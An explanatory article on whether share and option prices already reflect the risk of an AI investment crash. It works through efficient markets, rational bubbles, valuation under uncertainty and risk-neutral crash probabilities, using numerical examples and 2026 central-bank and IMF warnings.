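# Do market prices already reflect the risk of an AI crash?

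## What does it mean for a crash to be priced in?

Investors call a risk "priced in" when today's price already allows for it, based on how likely they think it is and how much they dislike bearing it. By late 2026, investors, central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were warning that shares and debt tied to artificial intelligence (AI) could fall sharply. A common reply was that everybody had heard this, so the price must already include it. People who say this can mean several things, some of which have little to do with prices.

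An AI crash would be a fall in AI-linked shares and debt much larger than a correction, which is a drop of at least 10 percent from a peak. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, written for the IMF, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) say the likely trigger is that AI investment and profits falter and optimistic expectations give way. The exposed businesses range from chipmakers, cloud companies and data centres to AI developers and start-ups, and a growing amount of bonds is exposed too. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives a Bank of England estimate that the hyperscalers, the large technology firms that run the biggest data centres, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total. Whether prices already reflect the risk of a crash matters now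 because they rest on what the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) calls "very ambitious earnings expectations", and because AI shares had already sold off that autumn.

### What a share price contains

A share is a claim on a company's future income. Money due later is worth less than money today, so a buyer discounts each year's expected income by a required rate of return and adds up the results. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write the sum like this:

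V₀ = Σ FCFₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + TV / (1 + r)ᵀ

V₀ is the value today, FCFₜ is the free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) in year t, r is the required return, and TV is the value of all cash flows after T, the last year forecast. The required return matters more for income further in the future. A payment of 100 due in ten years is worth about 56 today at a required return of 6 percent and about 46 at 8 percent. The value is 17 percent lower even though what the company will earn hasn't changed, which is one reason Vamvakidis and Wu count rising bond yields among the threats to AI valuations.

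The required return is the return on a safe asset plus a risk premium, the extra that investors expect for holding something that may lose value. The size of the premium depends on when the losses come as well as how big they are. *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics prize, derives the rule that an asset has to offer a higher return if it does badly when investors most value extra money. A share that halves in value in a recession, when its owners may also be losing their jobs, is worse to hold than one that halves at random. AI income may well carry this worse kind of risk, since Wang and Chen point out that it could move with the investment cycle, energy prices and the fortunes of a few very large companies.

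If a share will be worth 120 in a year with probability 0.8 and 50 with probability 0.2, its expected value is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 50 = 106. Investors who require a return of 6 percent will pay 106 / 1.06 = 100 for it.

Suppose an asset will be worth 120 in a year, or 50 if there is a crash, which has a one-in-five chance of happening. If the safe return is 3 percent a year, a certain 120 would cost 116.50 today. The chance of a crash lowers the price by 13.59, and investors' dislike of the risk lowers it by another 2.91, to 100. The crash is then fully and correctly priced in, but the holder still loses half if it happens.

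This is not a contradiction, because a price averages over possible outcomes and only one of them happens. The discount of 16.50 compensates the holder for the risk. In the good outcome, the holder collects it as part of a 20 percent gain, but it does not make the loss in a crash any smaller. The outcome is also weak evidence of whether the price was right. A drop to 50 would not prove that 100 was too high, nor would a rise to 120 prove that those who warned of a crash were wrong.

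### The efficient market hypothesis

The price of 100 was correct because the investors in the example had the probabilities right. Real investors have to estimate them. Under the efficient market hypothesis, prices still reflect available information, so no one can reliably use that information to earn more than fair compensation for risk. In *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1970) gave the standard definition of an efficient market as one whose prices always "fully reflect" available information.

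Competition among traders is supposed to price in new information. According to Chicago Booth, Fama's business school, traders who find a sign of higher future value buy the share, pushing its price up until they can no longer profit from the sign. Bad news has the opposite effect. A trader with good evidence that the crash in the example has a probability of 0.3 would value the share at 93.40 and sell at 100, and enough such selling would bring the price down. After that, as Econlib explains, the price should change only when expectations change, apart from the gradual rise that pays investors for risk.

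Fama sorted tests of the efficient-market hypothesis by the information that prices are supposed to reflect. Weak-form tests cover past prices, semi-strong tests cover all public information, and strong-form tests cover even what only insiders know. Warnings of an AI crash are public, so anyone who says the crash must be priced in because everyone has heard of it is relying on the semi-strong version of the hypothesis.

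The hypothesis does not require investors to agree. Fama held that disagreement is not evidence of inefficiency unless some investors can consistently judge the information better than the price does. He also called the hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true. In a sequel also titled *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) said the extreme version is "surely false" because information and trading cost money. He thought a weaker version was more sensible, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost as much as it earned.

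Some slack of this kind has to exist. *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026) retells Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 argument that if prices already reflected everything, nobody would pay for research, and without research prices could not reflect anything. Markets must therefore leave errors just large enough to repay the people who look for them. The practical questions for a crash are how large those errors can grow and how long they can last, and the hypothesis gives no number for either.

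### The joint-hypothesis problem

The efficient-market hypothesis is hard to test because a researcher can't show that a price is wrong without knowing the right price. Working out the right price takes a model of how much return investors should require for the risk, so every test of efficiency is also a test of that model. If the data don't fit, the researcher can't tell from them whether the market is inefficient or the model is wrong. Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem, and in 1991 he concluded that market efficiency by itself "is not testable".

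Institutional Investor gives the example of the capital asset pricing model, in which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the whole market. Researchers have found returns that should not occur if the model is right and prices are efficient. Investors may be mispricing shares, or the model may leave out risks that investors rightly care about, and researchers can't tell which from the returns alone.

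The example share has the same trouble. At a price of 100, the expected return is 20 percent minus 0.7 times the probability of the crash, so a whole range of beliefs fits one price:

| Probability of the crash | Expected value in a year | Expected return at a price of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 113 | 13% |
| 15% | 109.5 | 9.5% |
| 20% | 106 | 6% |
| 25% | 102.5 | 2.5% |

An outsider sees only the price of 100. A sceptic may put the probability of a crash at 25 percent, in which case buyers are accepting less than the safe return of 3 percent and the share is overpriced. Someone else may put the probability at 15 percent and consider the share underpriced. The outsider cannot tell from the price alone who is right, because it depends on both the probability of a crash and the extra return investors require for bearing that risk.

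Big crashes are too rare for their frequency to show whether prices reflected the risk. In an interview on The Joe Walker Podcast, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Fama said that testing a model of risk and return takes roughly a lifetime of data. Economists disagree about how to interpret the data that exist. Share prices are close to unpredictable over days and weeks, which supports the view that markets are efficient. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences found them quite predictable over several years: markets tend to do badly after prices have been high relative to earnings, and well after they have been low. This could be because bubbles (prices well above what future income can justify, held up by the hope of selling at a higher price) inflate and burst, or because the premium investors require for bearing risk varies for good reasons. Fama leaned towards the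 second explanation in 1991, but he conceded that the tests had not established it and probably never could.

We can identify mispricing without knowing the right model of risk when two assets have identical payoffs, because they should then have the same price. The Academy cites research that found a clear case, in which Royal Dutch Shell's shares traded at different prices in the American and Dutch markets. But AI shares have no such counterpart to compare them with. Wang and Chen measure the gap between an AI share's price and a modelled value of its future income. They accept that a wide gap may be a bubble or may only mean that the model leaves something out, such as businesses the company has yet to build.

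A high price does not prove that investors are ignoring the risk of a crash. Market efficiency does not prove that they have priced the risk correctly either, because it is not an established fact.

### Instruments that pay in a crash

A share price reflects the possibility of a crash along with everything else that might happen to the company. Some other contracts depend more directly on the bad outcomes.

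A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date, so it works as insurance against a fall. A put on the example share with a strike of 100 would pay 50 in the crash and nothing otherwise. Traders often quote an option's price as an implied volatility, the size of future price swings at which a standard option formula gives that price. When this insurance gets more expensive, implied volatility rises.

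The usual gauge for debt is the credit spread, the extra yield a borrower pays over a safe government bond. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default, and its price rises as default seems more likely.

All of these prices still include a premium. People will pay more for insurance than it returns on average because it pays out when they most need the money. A probability calculated directly from option prices (a risk-neutral probability) therefore usually overstates the chance of a crash.

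### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that an AI crash is priced in may mean any of these:

- Investors know about the risk.
- The price contains the right probability of it.
- The premium for bearing it is adequate.
- The event would do little harm.

Only the claims about the probability and the premium concern pricing.

Investors almost certainly know about the risk. In November 2026, 34 percent of the fund managers in Bank of America's monthly survey named an AI bubble as the top tail risk (an unlikely event with severe effects). Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) puts the October figure at 23 percent. But investors who know about a risk could put almost any price on it. Suppose every investor in the example knows the crash may come but puts its probability at 10 percent when it is really 20. They will pay 106.60 for a share with an expected value of 106, so they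 take an expected loss of 0.60 even though they know about the risk.

The same survey shows that managers can name a risk without expecting it to happen. HedgeCo's *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 52 percent of the managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, yet only 3 percent predicted a recession. The managers held 3.6 percent of their assets in cash, less than the month before. They had cut their technology holdings steeply, but on balance they still held more technology than their benchmarks. None of this proves that they had the probability wrong, since they may have judged that the likely return was worth the risk. As EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) notes, the poll records managers' views and cannot establish that a bubble exists.

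Investors can also estimate the probability of a crash correctly but demand too little return for bearing the risk. If everyone agreed on 20 percent but asked only for the safe return of 3 percent, the share would cost 102.91, and its buyers would earn nothing extra for taking a one-in-five chance of losing more than half their money. That might be reasonable if the crash were unrelated to the wider economy and the share made up a small part of each investor's savings, but it would be too little if the crash came with a recession and a fall in most other shares. The adequate premium therefore depends on how closely an AI crash would be tied to the wider economy.

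How much harm a crash would do is a separate question from whether it is priced in, since much of the harm may fall on people who never owned the shares. Vamvakidis and Wu describe 14 circular financing deals since 2023, in which AI companies fund one another and receive promises of future business in return. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, against $1.4 trillion in promised revenue. Trouble at one of the companies that received the money would lower its backers' expected sales and the value of their stakes at the same time, and weaken the debt as well. The ECB judges that euro-area banks have no material direct exposure to a correction in AI assets but could still suffer through their links with funds and other non-banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that the year's market swings had so far spread little from one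 market to another, but warned that AI financing was making such spread more likely. All of this could happen even if shareholders had priced the risk of a crash correctly. Conversely, a share can be mispriced without doing much wider harm. On the podcast, Fama agreed that buyers piling into GameStop, a video-game retailer, could have distorted its price, and added that this was a little company.

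## If investors know the danger, why have prices not already fallen?

Prices may already be lower than they would be if investors saw no danger. The share in the earlier example, worth 120 in a year or 50 after a crash, cost 16.50 less than it would have without the risk of a crash. A price chart would not show that discount, because nobody can observe what the share would have cost without that risk. AI shares did sell off in the autumn of 2026, but they may have carried a large discount for crash risk before then, and their discount may still be too small now.

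The argument that a known danger must be in the price goes like this:

1. Investors know that AI shares could crash.
2. An investor who thinks a share's expected return, crash included, is too low for its risk will sell the share or refuse to buy it.
3. The investors who behave this way have enough money to move the price.
4. Their selling lowers the price, which raises the expected return for the next buyer, until that return is fair.
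5. So someone who knows only what other investors know cannot expect to profit by betting against AI shares.

Someone who accepts this argument can still think a crash is likely. The argument concludes only that a public warning doesn't help investors decide whether to buy or sell. That conclusion is modest enough to be hard to attack, but steps 3 and 4 have weak points. Sceptics may find it too costly or dangerous to bet against a rising share, in which case the optimists set the price. The return will also be fair only if investors judge the probability of a crash about right, which takes more than having heard of the danger.

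### Known and unknown dates

Suppose everyone learns that a share trading at 100 will drop to 50 on 1 June, and that it pays no dividend before then. Nobody will pay 100 on 31 May for something worth 50 the next day, so the price drops on 31 May instead. The same reasoning applies to 30 May and every earlier day, so the price falls as soon as everyone learns the news. Economists call this backward induction. Hirano, Kishi and Toda (2025) note in *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* that it rules out a bubble at every date before a collapse whose date is known.

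Warnings about AI come with no such date, and people who agree on the danger disagree about its size. Uncertainty about the size need not change the price much. If the crash price of the example share is equally likely to be 30 or 70, instead of certain to be 50, the expected value is 0.8 × 120 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 106, as before. At a required return of 6 percent, the share still costs 100, though investors who especially fear the worst outcome would pay a little less. Either way, today's price reflects only the expected loss from a crash and the premium for bearing the risk, and the rest of the fall happens only if the crash does.

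A well-informed holder may not sell at 100. Selling avoids the possible drop to 50 but gives up an 80 percent chance of a rise to 120.

### Can constant bubble talk prevent a crash?

Widespread warnings of an AI bubble do not rule out a crash. In a popular but more extreme version of the argument, they do, because so many articles call AI a bubble that a crash could surprise no one. The table shows the example share as investors become more certain of the crash, with the required return held at 6 percent.

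| Probability investors give the crash | Price today | Loss if it happens | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 80.19 | 38% | 50% |
| 90% | 53.77 | 7% | 123% |

Fear makes the eventual crash smaller only by lowering the price beforehand. If investors were nearly certain of a crash, it would hardly hurt anyone when it came, because the share would already have lost almost half its value. At a price of 100, investors have heard the talk of a crash and put its probability at one in five. Their awareness of that risk doesn't make the crash any less likely.

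The claim is also self-defeating. If investors became convinced that talk of a crash had made one impossible, they would stop allowing for the risk. They would pay 116.50 for what they thought was a certain 120, and if they were wrong they would lose 57 percent instead of 50.

Talk of a bubble could also reduce the danger if it led lenders to lend less or companies to build fewer data centres. A crash might then be less likely or do less damage. But people can write about a bubble without acting on the danger, and such talk did not prevent the dot-com crash. Investors can even believe the warnings and hold on anyway, each planning to sell just before the others. They cannot all manage it, since every seller needs a buyer.

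### A bubble that everyone expects to burst

In the example so far, the price of 100 was a fair estimate of what the share would be worth. But investors can also knowingly hold something that costs more than its future income justifies. In 1982 the economists Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson showed how such a bubble can last even when every investor knows it will burst.

Hirano and Toda (2024), in *Rational Bubbles*, give the standard way of splitting up the price:

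P = V + B

V is the fundamental value, meaning the present value of all future dividends, and B is the bubble, the part that buyers pay because they expect to resell the share. Since B brings in no dividends, it has to earn its keep by growing. Suppose that it bursts with probability q in any year, leaving nothing, and otherwise grows at a rate g. Investors who require a return of r will hold it only if

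(1 − q)(1 + g) = 1 + r

which gives

g = (1 + r) / (1 − q) − 1

If the required return r is 8 percent and the yearly chance of a crash q is 15 percent, the bubble's growth rate g must be 1.08 / 0.85 − 1, or about 27 percent a year. The extra 19 points compensate holders for the chance of losing everything. If investors raise their estimate of q to 25 percent, the bubble has to grow by 44 percent a year for as long as it survives. So in this model, prices rise faster before a crash when investors think one is more likely.

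Usually only part of a price would be a bubble. Suppose a share priced at 100 consists of 60 of fundamental value and 40 of bubble, and pays no dividend this year. If the bubble survives, the fundamental part grows to 64.80 and the bubble to 50.82, so the share gains almost 16 percent. If the bubble bursts, the share falls to 64.80, a loss of 35 percent. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 108, which gives investors the 8 percent return they wanted.

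At these odds the bubble is more likely than not to burst within five years, and 96 percent likely to burst within twenty. A forecaster could be nearly certain of the crash and still have no profitable trade, because selling early gives up, on average, exactly as much in gains as it avoids in losses. Steps 1 to 5 of the argument all hold, yet the share is overpriced in the sense most people care about, because it costs far more than its dividends are worth. A fair expected return therefore doesn't guarantee that future income justifies the price.

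Theorists have found serious obstacles to such bubbles existing on real shares. Tirole (1982) argued in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* that speculation among rational traders generally relies on inconsistent plans, and that price bubbles rely on traders being short-sighted. If a fixed group of people trade a share among themselves, their plans to sell it at a profit before the end cannot all succeed.

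Another difficulty is that a rational bubble cannot start on a share that has none. B cannot be negative, because a share's owner can always keep it and collect the dividends. If B is zero today, its expected value next year must also be zero, and because B is never negative, it must then be zero in every case. Any rational bubble must therefore have been there since the share first traded, which makes it hard to explain an AI bubble this way in technology companies that listed decades ago.

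Dividends are the biggest difficulty for the idea that share prices contain a rational bubble. Hirano and Toda rely on a 2004 result by the economist Luigi Montrucchio: in an economy without economy-wide uncertainty, a share price contains a rational bubble only if its dividend yields, added up over all future years, come to a finite total. If the yield settles at any positive level, even 1 percent, the total grows without limit and there is no bubble. For a bubble to exist, the price would have to keep outgrowing the dividends for ever. *Rational Bubbles Attached to Real Assets* (2024) summarises a more general result, published by Manuel Santos and Michael Woodford in 1997, that rational investors cannot produce a bubble where dividends make up a non-negligible share of the economy's resources, as stock-market dividends seem to do.

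Hirano and colleagues have since built a model that gets around this, and they apply it to general-purpose technologies such as AI in a paper they revised in August 2026. In its simplest form, young people save a fixed fraction of their income by buying all the shares from the old, so share prices follow incomes rather than dividends. While a new technology is spreading unevenly through the economy, incomes grow faster than dividends, and the price rises further and further above what the dividends justify. When the technology matures, incomes and dividends grow at the same rate and the bubble collapses. Everyone in the model knows the collapse is coming, but not when. The chance of collapse in any year affects how long the bubble lasts, but not whether there is one.

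The theory no longer rules out a rational bubble in technology shares, but it does not make one likely. The main result for these shares assumes people are less risk-averse than most finance models do, and a model in which a bubble must occur is not evidence that AI shares contain one.

### How uncertainty can justify a high price

A price can also look absurdly high, and then collapse, with no bubble in it at all. The reason lies in a standard formula for a share whose dividend D grows at a constant rate g for ever, with a required return of r:

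P = D / (r − g)

Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of a share with a $1 dividend and a required return of 10 percent. If growth is certain to be 5 percent, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent, average growth is still 5 percent, but the share is worth $55.56, the average of its value at 1 percent growth ($11.11) and at 9 percent growth ($100). Uncertainty about growth raises the price because high growth adds far more value than low growth takes away.

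It also makes the price fragile. If investors shift the odds slightly, to 60 percent for the low rate and 40 percent for the high one, the share drops 16 percent, to $46.67. If they learn for certain that growth will be 1 percent, it falls by 80 percent. Investors who paid $55.56 would not have made a mistake, because the share was just as likely to go to $100, but the fall would look like a burst bubble.

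The example exaggerates, since no company can grow by 9 percent a year for ever. Pástor and Veronesi used a more careful model in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004, published in a journal in 2006), in which competition wipes out a company's extra profits after 20 years on average. They applied it to the Nasdaq, the American exchange where many technology companies list, on 10 March 2000, the day its main index peaked. Nasdaq companies then cost 8.55 times their book value, the accounting value of what shareholders own.

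The model gave a ratio of only 4.87 if investors knew average future profitability for certain. This assumed a risk premium of 3 percent on shares generally, and that Nasdaq companies were expected to earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than older companies. If investors were instead unsure of average future profitability, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the ratio rose to 7.41. A standard deviation of 3.38 points was enough to raise it to 8.55.

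Assuming enough uncertainty can justify almost any price, so Pástor and Veronesi used volatility as an independent check. If investors were that unsure, each piece of news should have moved prices a lot, and the model put the resulting volatility at about 47 percent a year. Actual volatility was 41 percent in March 2000 and averaged 47 percent over the year. That is a good match, but a bubble would also have made prices volatile, so the match doesn't show which explanation is right. The fit also depends on the model's other inputs. If competition arrives after 15 years instead of 20, investors have to expect extra profits of about 5 points a year. And with the profit expectations that worked for Yahoo and Cisco, the model could justify the prices of Amazon and Priceline only with implausibly high volatility of 147 and 192 percent.

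The two economists argued that irrationality was not needed to explain prices in the late 1990s, though they did not claim that investors were fully rational.

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, gave a different reason for the fall. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt few people, so investors ask for little extra return. As the whole economy starts to adopt it, its failure would hurt many more people. Investors then require a higher return, which pushes prices down even when the technology is succeeding. Investors in the model never expect prices to fall. The pattern looks like a bubble afterwards partly because historians study the technologies that took over, while investors at the time did not know which ones would.

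This second mechanism now looks doubtful. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the model with its original code and found that prices rose and then fell only when the economy had a single, preset date for deciding whether to adopt the technology. When adoption could happen at any time, the risk built up smoothly and prices kept rising. The 2009 paper had treated the two versions as much alike, but for the version without a preset date it reported only the ratio of price to book value, which can fall while the price rises.

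The dot-com data don't fit the mechanism well either. It requires prices to fall while profitability is still improving, but Gutierrez and Ready found that profitability fell along with prices. For AI companies, they found that prices and profitability rose together up to the end of 2025, even though about 70 percent of firms in one survey they cite were already adopting AI. They concluded that if an AI bubble bursts, wider adoption is unlikely to be the cause. Their criticism does not undermine the earlier argument about uncertain growth, and falling profits are the kind of bad news that would lower prices based on hopes of high growth.

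### Single shares and whole markets

All of this shows that prices could be right. It is harder to say whether they are, and the answer may depend on how large a part of the market one considers.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, faced this question in 2024 after writing a post about what a crash in AI shares might do. Todd used the implied volatility of options on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to estimate a 15 percent chance that its shares would fall by more than half within a year. Todd added, more speculatively, that booms and busts seemed likelier for shares that had risen a great deal and when new technologies were arriving. A commenter asked whether Todd thought traders of Nvidia options were "unaware of this".

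Todd agreed that it was most likely in the price already, but still had a broader doubt. Todd thought markets are least efficient in big booms and busts that involve whole asset classes, and better at pricing one asset against another within the same class. The commenter's question was fair, since option traders almost certainly know the history of technology booms. But it establishes only step 1 of the argument, that investors know about the danger.

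Todd's doubt resembles a well-known earlier view of the economist Paul Samuelson. He held that the stock market is "micro efficient" but "macro inefficient", meaning that it prices single shares against each other much better than it prices the market as a whole. A plausible reason is that an investor who thinks one chipmaker is too expensive compared with a rival can sell the first and buy the second, and will lose little if the whole industry rises or falls. There is no rival market to buy if the investor thinks the entire market is too expensive, and being proved right may take years.

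Jung and Shiller (2005), in *Samuelson's Dictum and the Stock Market*, tested the idea on American shares since 1926. They used the same formula as before, in which the dividend yield, D / P, equals r − g if the required return is constant. If investors require 8 percent, a share that yields 2 percent should have dividends growing at 6 percent, and one that yields 5 percent should have dividends growing at 3 percent. So if prices contain good forecasts, low yields should come before fast dividend growth. Jung and Shiller found this pattern when they looked company by company at 49 firms whose shares had traded without a break since 1926, but not when they took the same firms together.

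The evidence supports Samuelson, but it is limited. Companies that survive for 75 years are unusual, and 75 years of data contain only seven or eight separate decades for testing the market as a whole. The joint-hypothesis problem also applies. A change in the required return on all shares moves the market's yield even if expected dividends stay the same, but it largely cancels out when comparing companies with each other. So the market as a whole could fail this test even if investors had priced it correctly.

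AI shares are somewhere between the two cases. Traders can compare one chipmaker's price with another's, so those relative prices are probably quite accurate. But they have nothing similar to compare the whole group with, and the main question about an AI crash, how much income AI will eventually bring in and how soon, concerns the whole group. If Samuelson was right, a large error in the group's overall price could last.

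Prices could be wrong in either direction. Todd, who had about half of a personal share portfolio in AI companies, thought markets were still underpricing AI's long-run impact but also thought a crash quite possible. These views are consistent, as the example share shows. If its good outcome were 150 rather than 120, it would be worth 122.64 today. At a price of 100 it would be a bargain, but it would still have a one-in-five chance of falling by half.

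## How is the probability of a crash read from option prices?

The prices of put options imply a risk-neutral probability of a crash, which is the probability that would make those prices fair if investors did not mind risk. A forecaster then has to judge how much of that figure reflects the extra amount option sellers charge for bearing the risk.

### From two put prices to a probability

The price of a single put can't give the probability of a crash, because it depends on both how likely a crash is and how deep it would be. In early December 2025, the investment firm Elm Wealth (2025) looked up a one-year put on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The index stood at 6,870, the strike was 4,800 (about 30 percent lower) and the put cost 74. Ignoring interest, that price would be fair to a risk-neutral investor who saw a 10 percent chance of the index ending below 4,800, by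 740 points on average. It would be equally fair to one who saw a 5 percent chance of the index ending below 4,800, by 1,480 points on average.

Two puts with neighbouring strikes can separate the probability of a crash from its depth. Take the example share again, which costs 100 and in a year will be worth 120, or 50 after a crash, while the safe return is 3 percent. A put with a strike of 100 then costs 11.789, and one with a strike of 99 costs 11.553. An investor who buys the first and sells the second pays 0.236. If the share ends at 120, both puts expire worthless. If it ends at 50, the investor collects 50 on the first put and owes 49 on the second, which leaves 1. If it fell to 30 instead, the investor would collect 70 and owe 69, which also leaves 1. The pair is therefore a bet on whether the share crashes, regardless of how far it falls.

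Paying 0.236 today is the same as paying 0.243 in a year. A risk-neutral investor would consider that the fair price for a 24.3 percent chance of receiving 1.

Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger published the general rule in 1978:

P*(S ≤ K) = R_f × [put(K) − put(K − ε)] / ε

S is the share's price when the options expire, K is the strike, ε is the small gap between the two strikes, and R_f is the gross risk-free return, 1.03 in the example. The asterisk marks a risk-neutral probability. As the gap shrinks, the fraction approaches the slope of put prices against strikes. A real share can also end between the two strikes, where the pair pays only part of the full amount, so closer strikes give a more exact probability.

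Repeating the calculation at every strike gives a probability for every possible range of prices. De Vincent-Humphreys and Noss call this a standard technique among central banks in their 2012 Bank of England working paper, *Estimating probability distributions of future asset prices*. It assumes only that option prices offer traders no riskless profits.

### Why the answer is usually too high

The example share's real probability of a crash was 20 percent, but its options give 24.3 percent. The difference comes from the discount for risk in the share's price, not from a mistake. An investor can copy the put with a strike of 100 by selling short five-sevenths of a share (borrowing it and selling it) and putting 83.22 in the safe asset. This costs 11.79 and pays 50 in a crash and nothing otherwise, so the put must cost 11.79 too. The discount reduces what the investor receives for the borrowed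 share, which makes the copy, and therefore the put, more expensive. The put pays only 10 on average, so its buyers expect to lose about 15 percent of their money, much as people expect to lose a little on home insurance.

The overstatement also changes over time. Suppose investors become more frightened and the example share drops to 95, while the real probability of a crash stays at 20 percent. The risk-neutral probability rises to 31.6 percent. A forecaster who treated it as the real probability would report that a crash had become much more likely, when only the price of insurance had changed.

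Martin and Shi (2025), in *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile*, call this the "crying wolf" problem. They argue that risk-neutral probabilities overstate the danger most when markets are fearful, and for the shares most exposed to a general fall. People most want a good estimate at those times and for those shares. The 15 percent chance that Benjamin Todd took directly from the implied volatility of Nvidia's options in 2024 is also risk-neutral, so it needs the same caution.

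### Correcting for the dislike of risk

To remove the charge for risk, a forecaster must assume something about how much investors dislike losses. Martin and Shi imagine an investor who keeps all their wealth in the S&P 500, looks one period ahead, and has what economists call power utility:

u(W) = W^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

An extra dollar is worth W^(−γ) to this investor, where W is the investor's wealth and γ measures risk aversion. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much after the market has halved. Other investors may have different beliefs and tastes, since the method requires only that someone like this is content to hold the index at current prices.

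Such an investor values a payoff more highly in states where the market has done badly, in proportion to R_m^(−γ), where R_m is the market's gross return. Multiplying by R_m^γ undoes this:

P(R_i ≤ q) = E*[R_m^γ × 1(R_i ≤ q)] / E*[R_m^γ]

R_i is the share's gross return and q is the threshold, which is 0.8 for a fall of 20 percent. The term 1(R_i ≤ q) equals 1 if the fall happens and 0 if it doesn't. E* is an average that uses risk-neutral probabilities. When γ = 0, the formula gives the risk-neutral probability.

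Suppose the market loses 6.4 percent if the example share crashes and gains 6 percent if it does not. With γ = 2, the squared market returns are 0.876 and 1.124, and the formula gives

(0.243 × 0.876) / (0.243 × 0.876 + 0.757 × 1.124) = 0.20

which is the real probability. If the market instead lost 20 percent in the crash and gained 10.4 percent otherwise, the same share options would imply a probability of only 14 percent. The correction depends heavily on what the rest of the market does when the share crashes.

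Options on Apple give the risk-neutral distribution of Apple's share price, and options on the S&P 500 give the same distribution for the index. But a forecaster would need the joint distribution, which describes how the two move together. Deriving it would take options whose payoff depends on both, and prices for those are not available.

Martin and Shi illustrate the gap with a case in which Apple and the market each have a 5 percent risk-neutral probability of crashing. Those figures are consistent with the two always crashing together or never doing so. Suppose a market crash is a loss of 20 percent, the market otherwise gains about 1 percent, and γ is 2. If the two always crash together, Apple's real-world probability of crashing is 3.2 percent. If Apple crashes only when the market does not, it is 5.1 percent, slightly above the risk-neutral figure, because insurance that pays in good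 times is worth less. Any other link between the two gives a probability between 3.2 and 5.1 percent.

This is the idea behind the bounds that Martin and Shi derive. They use the Fréchet–Hoeffding theorem, which limits how two quantities can move together once their separate distributions are known. To get the lower bound, they find the market fall that has the same risk-neutral probability as the share's fall. If options put a 10 percent risk-neutral probability on the share losing a fifth of its value, they look for the market return, q_l, that the index has a 10 percent risk-neutral probability of ending at or below. They then work out the real-world probability of that market fall:

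E*[R_m^γ × 1(R_m ≤ q_l)] / E*[R_m^γ] ≤ P(R_i ≤ q)

Everything on the left comes from option prices and the assumed γ.

The lower bound is exact if the share's worst outcomes are also the market's worst outcomes, in the same order. The upper bound is exact only if the share does worst when the market does best. Most shares rise and fall with the market, so Martin and Shi expected the true probability to be close to the lower bound.

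Nvidia's falls in late 2026 broadly fit that expectation. On 20 November its shares lost 14 percent after reports that the American markets regulator was examining its accounts. The trouble was Nvidia's own, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) reported that three other chipmakers fell by more than 10 percent the same day and the S&P 500 by 3.7 percent. Smaller companies will fit the expectation less well because their own troubles hardly move an index, so the lower bound will tend to be too low for them.

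### How well the correction has worked

Martin and Shi tested their bounds on the companies in the S&P 500 from January 1996 to December 2022, with more than 155,000 monthly observations for each forecasting period. They looked at falls of at least 10, 20 and 30 percent over one, three, six and twelve months. The table gives their averages for the shortest and longest periods.

| Fall | Period | How often it happened | Lower bound | Risk-neutral probability | Upper bound |
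|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 month | 9.6% | 10.9% | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| 10% | 12 months | 23.8% | 20.9% | 34.1% | 46.6% |
| 20% | 1 month | 2.1% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 12 months | 15.2% | 12.3% | 23.6% | 34.0% |
| 30% | 1 month | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 12 months | 9.3% | 7.6% | 16.7% | 25.3% |

Over a year, the risk-neutral probability overstated falls of 30 percent by about four-fifths. The lower bound was somewhat too low, but much closer.

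A forecast that gives every company the same probability can be right on average without showing which companies are more likely to crash. Martin and Shi therefore checked whether crashes were more frequent when the forecast was higher. With an ideal forecast, crash frequency rises by one percentage point for each extra point of predicted probability, which is a slope of 1. The lower bound had slopes between 0.92 and 1.15 across all twelve combinations of size of fall and length of period, none significantly different from 1. The slope averaged about 0.70 for the risk-neutral probability and 0.50 for the upper bound.

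The risk-neutral probability did worst in the years that included the financial crisis and the pandemic. For falls of 20 percent over three months or more, its slope in those years was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Crashes are still hard to foresee. The lower bound explained only 2.4 to 5.7 percent of the variation in which shares crashed and when. Low figures are normal here, because even an investor who knew that each of ten shares had exactly a 10 percent chance of crashing couldn't tell which would crash.

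Martin and Shi also compared the lower bound with 15 facts about each company that earlier researchers had found useful, such as its past volatility, debt and recent returns. For falls of 20 percent within a month, the lower bound alone explained 5.65 percent of the variation, compared with 4.49 percent for all 15 facts together. When they combined the bound with the 15 facts, only short interest, which measures how heavily investors are betting against a share, still clearly added to the prediction. A rise of one standard deviation in short interest raised the predicted probability by 0.34 percentage points, compared with 3.02 points for the same rise in the lower bound.

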